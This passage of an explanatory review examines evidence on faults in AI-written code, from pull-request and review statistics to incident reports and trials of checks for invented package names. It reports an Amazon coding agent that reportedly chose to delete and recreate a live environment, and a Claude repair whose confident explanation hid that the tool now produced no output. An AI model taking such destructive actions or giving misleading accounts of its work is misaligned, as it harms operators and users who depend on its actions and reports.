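Complexity scores can even improve when the code gets worse. They typically count features such as branches and nested loops, and a check for duplicates adds a branch, so a program that omits the check scores slightly better. The three results are compatible, because developers can write larger changes, with more for a reviewer to criticise, and still undo few of them.

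### Why few reversions say little about silent faults

In the company study, He and colleagues counted how many pull requests were themselves reversions, and found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be. They did not follow each AI-written change to see whether someone later undid it, so the result does not show that AI code was not reverted more often, although people often summarise it that way.

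The share can also look low because output is growing. Some of a month's reversions undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests. The researchers estimate that in April 2026 developers made 1.4 times as many reversions as they would have without AI, but 1.8 times as many pull requests. At those rates, a company that would have had 10 reversions among 1,000 pull requests without AI would have 14 among 1,800. The share would fall from 1% to about 0.8%, even though the company would have four more failures to deal with.

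A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. The last step is unlikely when the fault is an omission. Removing the refund program because it lacks a duplicate check would also remove the part that pays refunds. A programmer would normally add the check in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix.

Bug fixes did increase faster than other work, to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired generated code or cleared a backlog of older bugs. In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. Two weeks is enough to find many crashes, but a refund paid twice might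 go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts.

The company's developers may also have been noticing fewer of the faults. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If the number of faults per change doubled while the chance of noticing each one halved, the reversion rate would stay the same. The study doesn't show that this happened, but the reversion rate can't rule it out. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. That seems right for faults that stop a service or break a feature, because people tend to notice those and revert the changes quickly.

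*Debt Behind the AI Boom (2026)* describes a way to track faults without waiting for someone to report them. The method finds the static analysis warnings that an AI-written commit introduced, then checks whether they remain in the latest version of the project. It can detect faults that nobody has noticed, but only if an analysis rule describes them. It would miss a bug that issues the same refund twice, because no general rule covers that.

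### Pull requests written by agents

Most of the code in these comparisons involved a person working with an AI tool. Coding agents can also open pull requests themselves, and many of the 2026 studies of them use the same dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 GitHub projects. A smaller set of 33,596, from projects with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity), includes the reviews and comments.

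According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates (2026)*, OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests in the smaller set, or 65%, and Claude Code wrote 459, just over 1%. An average across the whole dataset therefore mostly describes Codex as it was in 2025. But Claude Code was the most widely used agent in a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. The collection also depends on visible signs such as bot accounts and labels, so it misses agent code that people submitted under their own names.

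Comparing these pull requests with human ones is harder still. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation? (2026)* began with a pilot study of changes meant to make software faster, using data that ended in August 2025. After filtering, 324 changes from agents and 83 from people remained. The agents' changes came from projects with at least 100 stars and the human ones from projects with at least 500, so any difference between the groups could come from the projects rather than from who wrote the code. The researchers built a new dataset for their main study.

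Comparing agents and people within the same project is fairer, but often impossible. *VeeReview (2026)* sampled 3,760 agent-written pull requests, and 2,194 of them (58%) had no suitable human-written counterpart in the same project, so a same-project comparison would leave them out.

### How much review the code receives

Experiments that labelled code as AI-written found little sign that people read it less carefully, but in real projects AI-written code often gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and this share hardly changed over the period studied. The share for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

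Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others, some of which may contain undetected AI code. Larger pull requests could also lower the rate, because reviewers don't necessarily write twice as many comments on twice as many lines.

*On Autopilot? (2026)* finds that most open-source pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from people with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For pull requests written only by people, the pattern was reversed. A newcomer's change normally seems to need more checking, since newcomers are less likely to know the project's unwritten rules.

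In the company study, by contrast, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments. Human review fell across the company as the number of pull requests grew, and automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

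These findings are compatible with the labelling experiments, which measured how participants read code they had agreed to review. Developers in a real project can also approve a change without comment or leave it to a bot. At the company, about half of pull requests got a human approval with no written comment, both before and after the increase in output. Some of those reviewers may have read every line, but the records can't show how many.

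### What developers report in surveys

Developers can tell researchers things that project records don't contain, such as how they work and what annoys them. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its content for use in AI models. The respondents are also not a random sample of programmers because, as Our World in Data points out, frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

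Stack Overflow asked how much respondents trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and 14,304 people answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
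| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. Most of that increase could come from the change in answer choices. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow asked about "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", with choices from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". By that page's count, 33% trusted the output and 46% distrusted it. A programmer who checks everything might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their opinion.

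The most popular answer in 2026 also does not specify what people think they can easily verify. Someone who has run a program successfully may believe they have verified it, even if the code lacks a necessary check.

In a 2025 developer survey, 66% of 31,476 respondents said they had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common frustration, and 45% said that debugging AI code took more time. These figures don't measure how often the problems occur, because someone who met one such solution all year counts the same as someone who meets them daily. They also don't separate unwanted additions from missing checks, since "almost right" could describe either.

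Evidence about how people check AI output is thinner. Stack Overflow reports that 93% of respondents consider it at least somewhat important for an AI tool to cite its sources. This measures what people value, although Stack Overflow presents it as an answer to how they verify AI output. The finding also suits the company, which wants AI tools to credit its users' answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that generating code in familiar areas was the most common use of AI in software development, at 67%, while only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. People may be limiting the risk by choosing tasks where they can recognise a bad answer.

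In the interviews by Tufano and colleagues, all 20 participants said they checked code in several ways, most often by reading it and running tests. Nineteen said that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading. The interviewers had recruited people they knew, so the group may be more careful than most. People can also misreport how careful they are, as the eye-tracking experiment showed.

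Self-reports are least reliable on how often generated code causes outages. A developer may remember that a service failed without knowing which change caused it, or whether a model wrote that change. CodeRabbit cites a report in which pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5%. Together, these imply about 48% more incidents per author. But the report compares one year with the next, not AI code with human code, so larger changes, less review or better reporting could also explain the rise in incidents.

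## Incident reports

People who write incident reports can trace a failure to the line of code that caused it, because they start from the failure and work backwards. Survey answers and project records rarely make that connection. Incident reports also show how a fault got past each check, though not how often this happens.

### An error log that became an endless loop

In 2025 the software company sketch.dev had a language model refactor some code, or reorganise it without changing what it does. According to Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), the model changed `break` to `continue` while moving a block from one file to another. This turned a line that logged an error into an endless loop and crashed the system.

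A made-up Python program shows the difference between the two words:

```python
while True:
    try:
        message = connection.read()
    except ConnectionError as error:
        log(error)
        break
    handle(message)
```

If the connection closes, `break` exits the loop, so the program logs only one error. With `continue` instead, the program endlessly tries to read from the closed connection, fails and logs the error again.

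The new word was a hallucinated token, because a request to move code gives no reason to change its behaviour. Both words are legal at that point, so the program starts without an error message. In my example, the loop also works normally until the connection fails, so a test with a healthy connection would pass.

The company's developers reviewed the change but missed the error. In an account quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, they call it a "small enough change in a larger code movement that we didn't notice it". Git, which most programmers use to track changes, can recognise a whole file that somebody has moved and edited, but not a smaller passage. The reviewer therefore sees a long deletion in one place and a long, almost identical addition in another, and has to compare them by eye. The developers add that the same kind of error had caused trouble long before language models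 existed.

Readers of Schneier's post disagreed about the remedy. One was surprised that the team had relied on manual review and suggested running the same automated tests on the old and new code. Another, David Leppik, replied that the model had probably written or updated the tests too, and that programmers often don't test error handling. He guessed that a model gets more than 99% of the lines right in a large refactoring, which leaves one or two bugs in 500 changed lines. If each line independently had a 99.8% chance of being right, a 500-line change would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

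Leppik says the company's solution is to let the agent copy and paste, so that software moves the text unchanged and the model doesn't have to reproduce it token by token. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, wants to hold people accountable instead of restricting the model. Accountability might make reviewers more careful, but somebody did review this change, and copying would have prevented the error even if the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

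### A repair that removed the crash and the output

The security company Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied between two software projects. A developer who suspected such copying ran Vendetect, and it stopped with an error. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes what happened when the developer asked Claude for help.

Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself. Recursion can crash a Python program if it goes too deep, so Claude rewrote the function as a loop and submitted a long pull request with a detailed explanation. Vendetect's author reviewed it and found the explanation plausible. When he ran the new version, it no longer crashed, but it produced no output. The project's unit tests, which check small parts of the program separately, were also failing.

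For a plagiarism detector, an empty result is worse than a crash, because the user could easily conclude that nobody had copied anything. The tests did expose the fault, so it was not strictly a silent failure. Apparently nobody had run them before submitting the change, or nobody had acted on the test results.

The author went back to the original code and found the real cause after a few minutes of debugging. The developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in the capitalization of one letter. The Mac's file system normally treats such names as the same, so Git reported an error. Vendetect passed this error on and printed a stack trace, the list of functions running when the error occurred. The author kept his recursive function and changed Vendetect to show a clearer message in this case.

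Trail of Bits compares the model to a programmer on their first day with an unfamiliar project. Claude either missed or discounted the fact that the inputs limited this function to a few recursive calls. But missing background can't fully explain the mistake. Just before the stack trace, Vendetect had printed the Git error that pointed to the real cause, although the developer may not have given Claude all of the output.

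The article also describes a smaller change in behaviour. The author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python. All three wrote the obvious translation, and none mentioned that Python integers, unlike C integers, can grow without limit. Whether this matters depends on what the original programmer wanted to happen when the number reached C's limit, which can't be determined from the C code.

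### A database engine that passed its own tests

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a program works when models wrote both the program and the tests. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* describes a database engine that Claude, Codex and Gemini built in Rust, modelled on the widely used SQLite. The models wrote about 19,000 lines of code, and the engine passed all 282 of its AI-written tests. The project left out SQLite's official test suite because the engine would certainly have failed it.

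A reader then found a basic error in the engine. In SQL, the database query language, NULL stands for a missing value and `||` joins two pieces of text. Joining anything to NULL should give NULL, but the engine turned `null || 'hello'` into "NULLhello". If a company used such an engine to join customers' titles to their surnames, a customer with no title might receive a letter addressed to "NULLGarcia". The engine was an experiment, so the error probably harmed nobody. The 282 tests evidently didn't cover this rule. SQLite's own tests would have provided a standard that didn't depend on the models' understanding of SQL.

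Tests that compare only answers can also fail to reveal that a program lacks a shortcut. A database can find a row by reading the table from the start or by following an index, and it returns the same row either way. If each step through the index chooses among 100 branches, three steps can find any of a million rows, whereas reading from the start goes through 500,000 rows on average. A test with ten rows would pass with or without the index. The engine's creator lists this kind of index among its features, but only a timing test on a large table would show whether the engine uses it whenever it should.

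### Live applications without access rules

Web applications built with AI have repeatedly lacked rules about who may read or change their data. Many of them use Supabase, a database hosting service. The user's browser sends requests straight to the database with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is safe to publish as long as the database has row-level security, which is rules that decide which rows each person may see or edit. Without these rules, anyone with the key can read everything.

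An ordinary user would not notice that the rules are missing, because the application sends only the requests its designer intended. An attacker can copy one of those requests and edit it to fetch the whole table.

In his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer recounts obtaining the email addresses of about 500 people in March 2025 from a site built on Lovable, a service that creates applications from written descriptions. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. It found 303 inadequately protected web addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed information included phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

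The script didn't log in or look beyond the home pages, so it could have missed problems. On the other hand, some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't explain how the script recognised those. He worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and had no comparison group of applications that people had written themselves.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. The following made-up rule would satisfy such a check:

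```sql
CREATE POLICY "read users" ON users FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

The condition after `USING` determines who may read a row, and `true` lets everyone read every row. A useful check would have to log in as one user, request another user's data and confirm that the request is refused.

Palmer tested the original site again in May. It now restricted requests from logged-in users, but a request with no login details got around the restriction. He added a record with its payment status set to "paid" without paying. He published the flaw five days later.

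The official entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), marks the flaw as disputed. Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. That might be reasonable for professional programmers, but Palmer suspected that many customers didn't understand row-level security, and people who don't know they need a rule can't ask for it. The coding agents in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, also did badly on access control when the specification didn't mention it.

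A larger exposure followed in January 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The security company Wiz found the Supabase key within minutes of opening the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a request that should have returned nothing or an error instead returned the agents' secret login tokens. The database exposed 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. It also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Moltbook also lacked a limit on how fast one person could register agents.

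Moltbook responded quickly, but the repair took four attempts. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook protects three tables, including the one with the tokens |
| February 1, 00:13 | Moltbook protects four more tables, including private messages |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
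| 00:50 | Wiz finds more exposed tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook protects all the tables |

Each of the early repairs covered only part of the problem. Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting. The founder stated that AI wrote the code, but not whether a model failed to set up the rules or the founder skipped a step it had recommended.

### Amazon's disputed outages

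The Financial Times has linked several Amazon outages to AI tools, but Amazon disputes much of its reporting. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises both sides. One of the outages hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in December 2025 and lasted 13 hours. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

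Amazon blames user error. It says somebody set the access permissions wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

Both accounts could be true, since either narrower permissions or a more cautious plan would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems, which makes a repeat less likely under either explanation.

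The other dispute concerns Amazon's online shop, which had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of an internal document about them. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Whoever deleted it could have been correcting an error or trying to avoid embarrassment.

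Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because, it says, its systems should have limited the damage from an engineer's mistake. But the tool's wrong advice still seems to be part of the cause, even if it is not an error in generated code.

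NDTV, citing Business Insider, gives figures for two of the outages. On March 2, Amazon's shop displayed wrong delivery times and lost 120,000 orders, partly because of the company's AI assistant Q. On March 5, it lost 6.3 million orders after somebody released a change without formal approval. The outage reportedly linked to AI accounted for about 2% of the orders lost in the two.

Amazon's response is also in dispute. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review each change. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon denies this. Its denial and NDTV's account can both be true if the two-person rule applies to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI.

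Some records omit the dispute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database of AI incidents, and its summary of this case carries the label "AI generated". OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages, including some at AWS, to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies this, but a researcher who counted entries in the database would record the case as confirmed.

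### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people suspected a common cause. The headline of Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026), published in The Week on November 18, treats AI as that cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the organisations' own explanations in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

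| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, linked to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A fault in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

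The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that its outage had not come from AI or agents, but the other explanations leave open whether a language model wrote any of the faulty code. Microsoft's defect had been in place since the company began installing the fix in the summer, so a fault can stay hidden for months even when AI isn't involved.

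AI was indirectly connected to at least one outage. It had helped researchers find security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The outage is not evidence that generated code is unreliable, though it could reasonably be called AI-related.

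Even if an incident report confirms that generated code caused an outage, it doesn't show that generated code is riskier than human code. Suppose a model writes 70% of a company's changes, and its changes are as likely to cause an outage as those written by people. About 70% of the outages would then come from the model's changes. To show a higher risk, an investigator would need to know how many changes of each kind caused no trouble, and incident reports don't include those numbers.

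### Which failures become incident reports

Like the bug-fix commits in the previous section, incident reports cover only faults that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. The loop at sketch.dev was noticed because it crashed a system, and Vendetect's author noticed a fault because he knew what his tool's output should look like. The missing access rules became public because outsiders looked for them.

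Many of the people who wrote these reports also have a commercial interest. Trail of Bits and Wiz sell security services, Palmer worked for a competitor, and Amazon sells the tools it defends. These interests affect which cases become public and how strongly the reports blame or defend AI. They don't make the technical findings wrong, and Moltbook confirmed Wiz's findings by fixing the problems.

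Successful changes get much less attention than failed ones. Willison (2026) relays an account of one exception, the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust by coding agents. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026 and starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the translation had few obvious faults, but users might not have noticed a missing check.

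## Trials of checks that catch invented names

The refund program's fake import is easier to detect than its missing duplicate check, because registries and installed libraries list the names that exist. A tool can check names against these lists while the model is writing or afterwards.

### Blocking a package name before it is complete

The software that runs a model picks each token according to its probability, so it can block a token by setting that probability to zero. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to filter Python package names. Once the model writes `pip install` inside a code block, the filter blocks any token that would make the text stop matching the beginning of at least one of 706,618 names on PyPI. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete name on the list.

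The hypothetical registry from the theory section held `sun-maps`, `sun-data` and `tidewatch`, and a model asked for tide tables invented `tide-data`. With the filter, the same model would go through three steps:

1. After `pip install`, the model prefers the token `tide`. The filter allows it, because `tidewatch` begins that way.
2. The model gives a hyphen a probability of 60%, `watch` 30% and a line break 10%. No name begins with `tide-`, and `tide` alone is not a package, so the filter removes the hyphen and the line break. After rescaling, `watch` has a probability of 100%.
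3. `tidewatch` is a complete name, so the filter allows a line break and the command ends.

Here the only name left suits the request. But the filter can't undo an earlier token. If the model had started with `sun-`, it could only have produced `sun-maps` or `sun-data`, and the filter would have accepted either.

In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the recommended packages did not exist when the models ran without PackMonitor. With it, the figure was zero for every model. The design nearly guarantees this, because a name that isn't on the list can't appear. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. Converting the list into a searchable form takes about 4.4 seconds, but the software does this once and can reload the result in less than a tenth of a second.

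Retraining was less effective and did more damage. Fine-tuning two of the models on examples without invented names lowered their rates of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66% and from 26.28% to 10.27%, but their HumanEval scores fell by 27 and 14 percentage points. PackMonitor left those scores unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it has no side effects, because short programming exercises seldom need an install command and the filter would rarely act.

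Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the real packages that replaced the invented ones suited the requests. They tested only install commands in chat answers, not import lines, dependency files or the work of coding agents. The filter has to run inside the software that picks the tokens, which programmers generally can't change when they use a commercial model over the internet.

### Filtering every token by type

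A similar filter can cover functions and variables as well as packages. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as number or text, and every function accepts only certain types. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a filter that rejects any token that would make it impossible to complete the program without breaking these rules. It works for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

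In one example, a program stores a number as `num` and the model has written `parseInt(num`. CodeLlama 34B continues with `, 10)`, which would cause a compilation error because `parseInt` takes text, not a number. The filter rejects that continuation, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and allows `.toString()`. The model then completes the program correctly. The filter also rejects any name that is not defined in the program or its libraries.

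On two sets of short exercises, the filter reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% and 56%. Enforcing syntax rules alone would have prevented at most 9% and 5% of the failures. The typical program took 39% longer to write on one set and 52% longer on the other. However, Mündler and colleagues used the filter only to rewrite programs that had already failed to compile.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying the same filter to every program made all six models do worse on the HumanEval exercises at a low temperature. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the exercises without the filter and 72.3% with it.

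This happened because the filter rejects some correct code. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the filter doesn't. The filter would have rejected 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without it. In one exercise, the model had to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The filter blocked this, so the model completed `is` as `isNaN`, a real function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

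Biagiola and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested a complete filter, one that accepted every valid file in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. It raised the success rate by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they changed the filter to reject some valid features, performance fell by as much as 97%. It therefore seems safer to use an incomplete filter only for a second attempt, after code generated without it has failed to compile, than to apply it to all code.

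### Comparing finished code with the library

Compilers for languages such as Java, Rust and TypeScript normally reject a program that calls a nonexistent function. Python doesn't check the name until the program reaches that line, so Python programmers need a separate tool to find the error earlier.

*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that parses generated code into a tree of its parts and extracts every function call. The tool then imports each library, lists its functions, and compares the calls with the list. If a program calls `pd.read_exel`, the tool reports that pandas, a library for tables of data, has no such function and replaces the name with the closest match, `pd.read_excel`.

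The researchers tested the tool on 200 short programs that they had GPT-5 write, 161 with a fault and 39 without. It caught 141 of the faults (87.6%), repaired 124 (77%) and raised no false alarms. Checking all 200 programs took less than 0.2 seconds. But with 39 correct programs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. The faults were made for the test, and 48 were just missing imports. The tool still missed some simple cases, such as `plt.plotx` instead of `plt.plot`.

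Khati and colleagues stress that the tool never runs the generated code. But the tool imports Python libraries to build its list, and importing a library runs code in it, so a malicious package could run harmful code at that point. A programmer would need to check the package before using the tool on it.

Mypy and Pyright avoid this risk because they read descriptions of a library without importing it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran both tools on programs written by six models, most of them older, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with invented library features, depending on the model and the benchmark.

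The higher figures are misleading, because a tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. The researchers read 200 failures from each of three benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the two tools together flagged 56.7% of the failures but correctly identified the problem in only 37.6%. On the other two benchmarks, they correctly identified the problem in 4% and 10%. False alarms were also common. On one benchmark, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged contained any error.

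Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimate that, even with better tools, static analysis could detect at most 48.5% to 77% of these failures in Python. In pandas, for instance, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of result from averaging two, and each type has its own functions. If a tool can't determine how many columns the program will select, it can't determine which functions the result will have.

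### Registry lookups and false alarms

Looking up a package in its registry is simpler, but the tool has to know which names should be there. The modules that come with Python, such as `csv`, `os` and `math`, are not on PyPI, so a tool that looked up every import there would flag the refund program's correct `import csv` along with the fake import. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that this mistake alone raised the apparent rate of invented Python names from 24.7% to 32.3%.

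The same study compared seven methods of preventing invented names without retraining the model. Eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The table gives the average share of invented names for ordinary sampling and three of the seven methods. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer. Retrieval adds information about five packages from the registry to the request.

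| Language | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but it made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The study suggests the npm registry search was at fault. These rates are far higher than the 3.6% to 5.0% that Churilov measured for larger models, so larger models may not improve by as much.

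A model can avoid inventing packages by recommending fewer of them. In Python, retrieval reduced the number of real packages and modules that the models named by about 12%, and greedy decoding reduced it by about 36%. But some of the lost suggestions were not useful. When the researchers compared the answers with packages whose descriptions matched the task, greedy decoding scored best for usefulness. They did not include retrieval in this ranking, so it is unclear from the ranking whether retrieval lost relevant suggestions while lowering the error rate.

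The defences were much weaker when the request itself contained a fabricated package name. With ordinary sampling, 47% to 93% of the names recommended in response to such requests were invented. Retrieval or self-refinement did best in 29 of the 32 combinations, but in Ruby no defence brought any model's share of invented names below 55%.

### A second check for registered names

A lookup only confirms that a package exists, so Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check for suspicious packages that are already on PyPI. They ran it on code from Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a programmer's own computer. If either check flags a package, the system asks the model to try again, and after two failed attempts it switches to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

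The small model's first attempt passed both checks on 186 of 300 requests, many of which were designed to provoke invented names. Another attempt by the small model produced passing code for 28 more, and the larger model did so for 14, bringing the total to 76%. The larger model fixed few of the remaining cases, probably because the two Llama models tend to invent the same names.

Raj and Sahu report that the small model failed on 28.7% of requests, down from 79% in their first version, though the two sets of requests were different. Much of the drop came from fewer false alarms. The first version mistook ordinary words and abbreviations, such as `github` and `np`, for package names, and it flagged correct import names that differ from the package's name on PyPI.

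Some false alarms probably remain. The final system flagged 179 names, of which 90 were registered on PyPI. The paper describes these 90 as low-quality packages or imitations of well-known ones, but 54 of them are import names of real projects. For example, the correct way to import the image library Pillow is `import PIL`, but PyPI also has a separate package called `pil`, so the system checks that package instead and raises an alarm. The warning would be justified only if the model had told the user to install `pil`.

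The second check uses a machine-learning model with ten measurements, but its results depend mostly on two of them, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. A one-line rule based on those two did equally well. An attacker could easily add a GitHub link, and the researchers did not test whether this would defeat the check.

### When the attacker already owns the name

A registry lookup accepts an invented name once an attacker has registered it, and PackMonitor would accept it too after the next update of its list. A newer method that trains models to stop inventing names has the same problem. It uses the registry to decide which names are real, so an attacker can make an invented name count as correct by registering it first.

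Registries can refuse some names. PyPI blocks names that are on a prohibited list or too similar to existing ones. After Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 invented Python names, the team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them. This is the best evidence for any defence against registration, but it covers only names that all five models he tested had invented.

A company could go further and allow only packages that its staff have inspected. PackMonitor can use such a list instead of the full registry, but its developers only suggest this and haven't tested it. An approved list would keep out a newly registered malicious package, unless somebody approved it by mistake. However, a model that can't name the package it needs may pick an unsuitable one from the list, as the `isNaN` case suggests. Checking the finished code instead, and asking a person about any unapproved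 package, would avoid that.

A rule that flags new packages is also untested, and Raj and Sahu leave package age for future work. A one-year limit would have flagged all 25 registrations Churilov found, because they were at most about six months old. It would also flag every legitimate new package, and an attacker could avoid it by registering a name and waiting a year.

Programmers are often advised to pin package versions and install packages in isolation, but none of these trials tests either practice. Pinning means recording the exact version of each package, so that a later malicious update is not installed automatically. It does not help if the pinned version is already malicious. Isolated installation means trying a package on a system without passwords or private data. This limits the damage, but a package that does nothing harmful there can still do harm after the programmer moves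 it into a live system.

### What the checks would find in the refund program

PackMonitor would miss the refund program's fake import because it acts only on install commands, but a registry lookup would catch it. If the programmer then switches to a real package that has no `send` function, the catch-all handler hides the error when the program runs. An interface checker can still report the missing function because it checks the code without running it.

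| Fault | PackMonitor | Registry lookup | Interface or type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake payment package | Only in an install command | Caught | Usually caught |
| Real package without `send` | Missed | Missed | Often caught |
| Unrequested rounding | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Discarded errors | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No duplicate check | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The checks can't detect that the rounding was unrequested, because `round` is a real function and the program calls it correctly. Automatic repair can even produce this kind of fault. In one of the programs that Khati and colleagues tested, the model had written `np.arrya`, and their tool corrected it to `np.array`, which creates a list of numbers. The task required `np.mean`, which calculates an average. The repair removed a misspelling that would have stopped the program with an error, but left it calling the wrong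 function.

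## Trials of tests, specifications and proofs that expose missing behaviour

A programmer can't find the missing duplicate check from the refund program's code alone, because paying every row is reasonable if each row is a different refund. Finding missing behaviour therefore requires an oracle from outside the code, such as a known answer, a general rule, another program for the same task or a formal specification.

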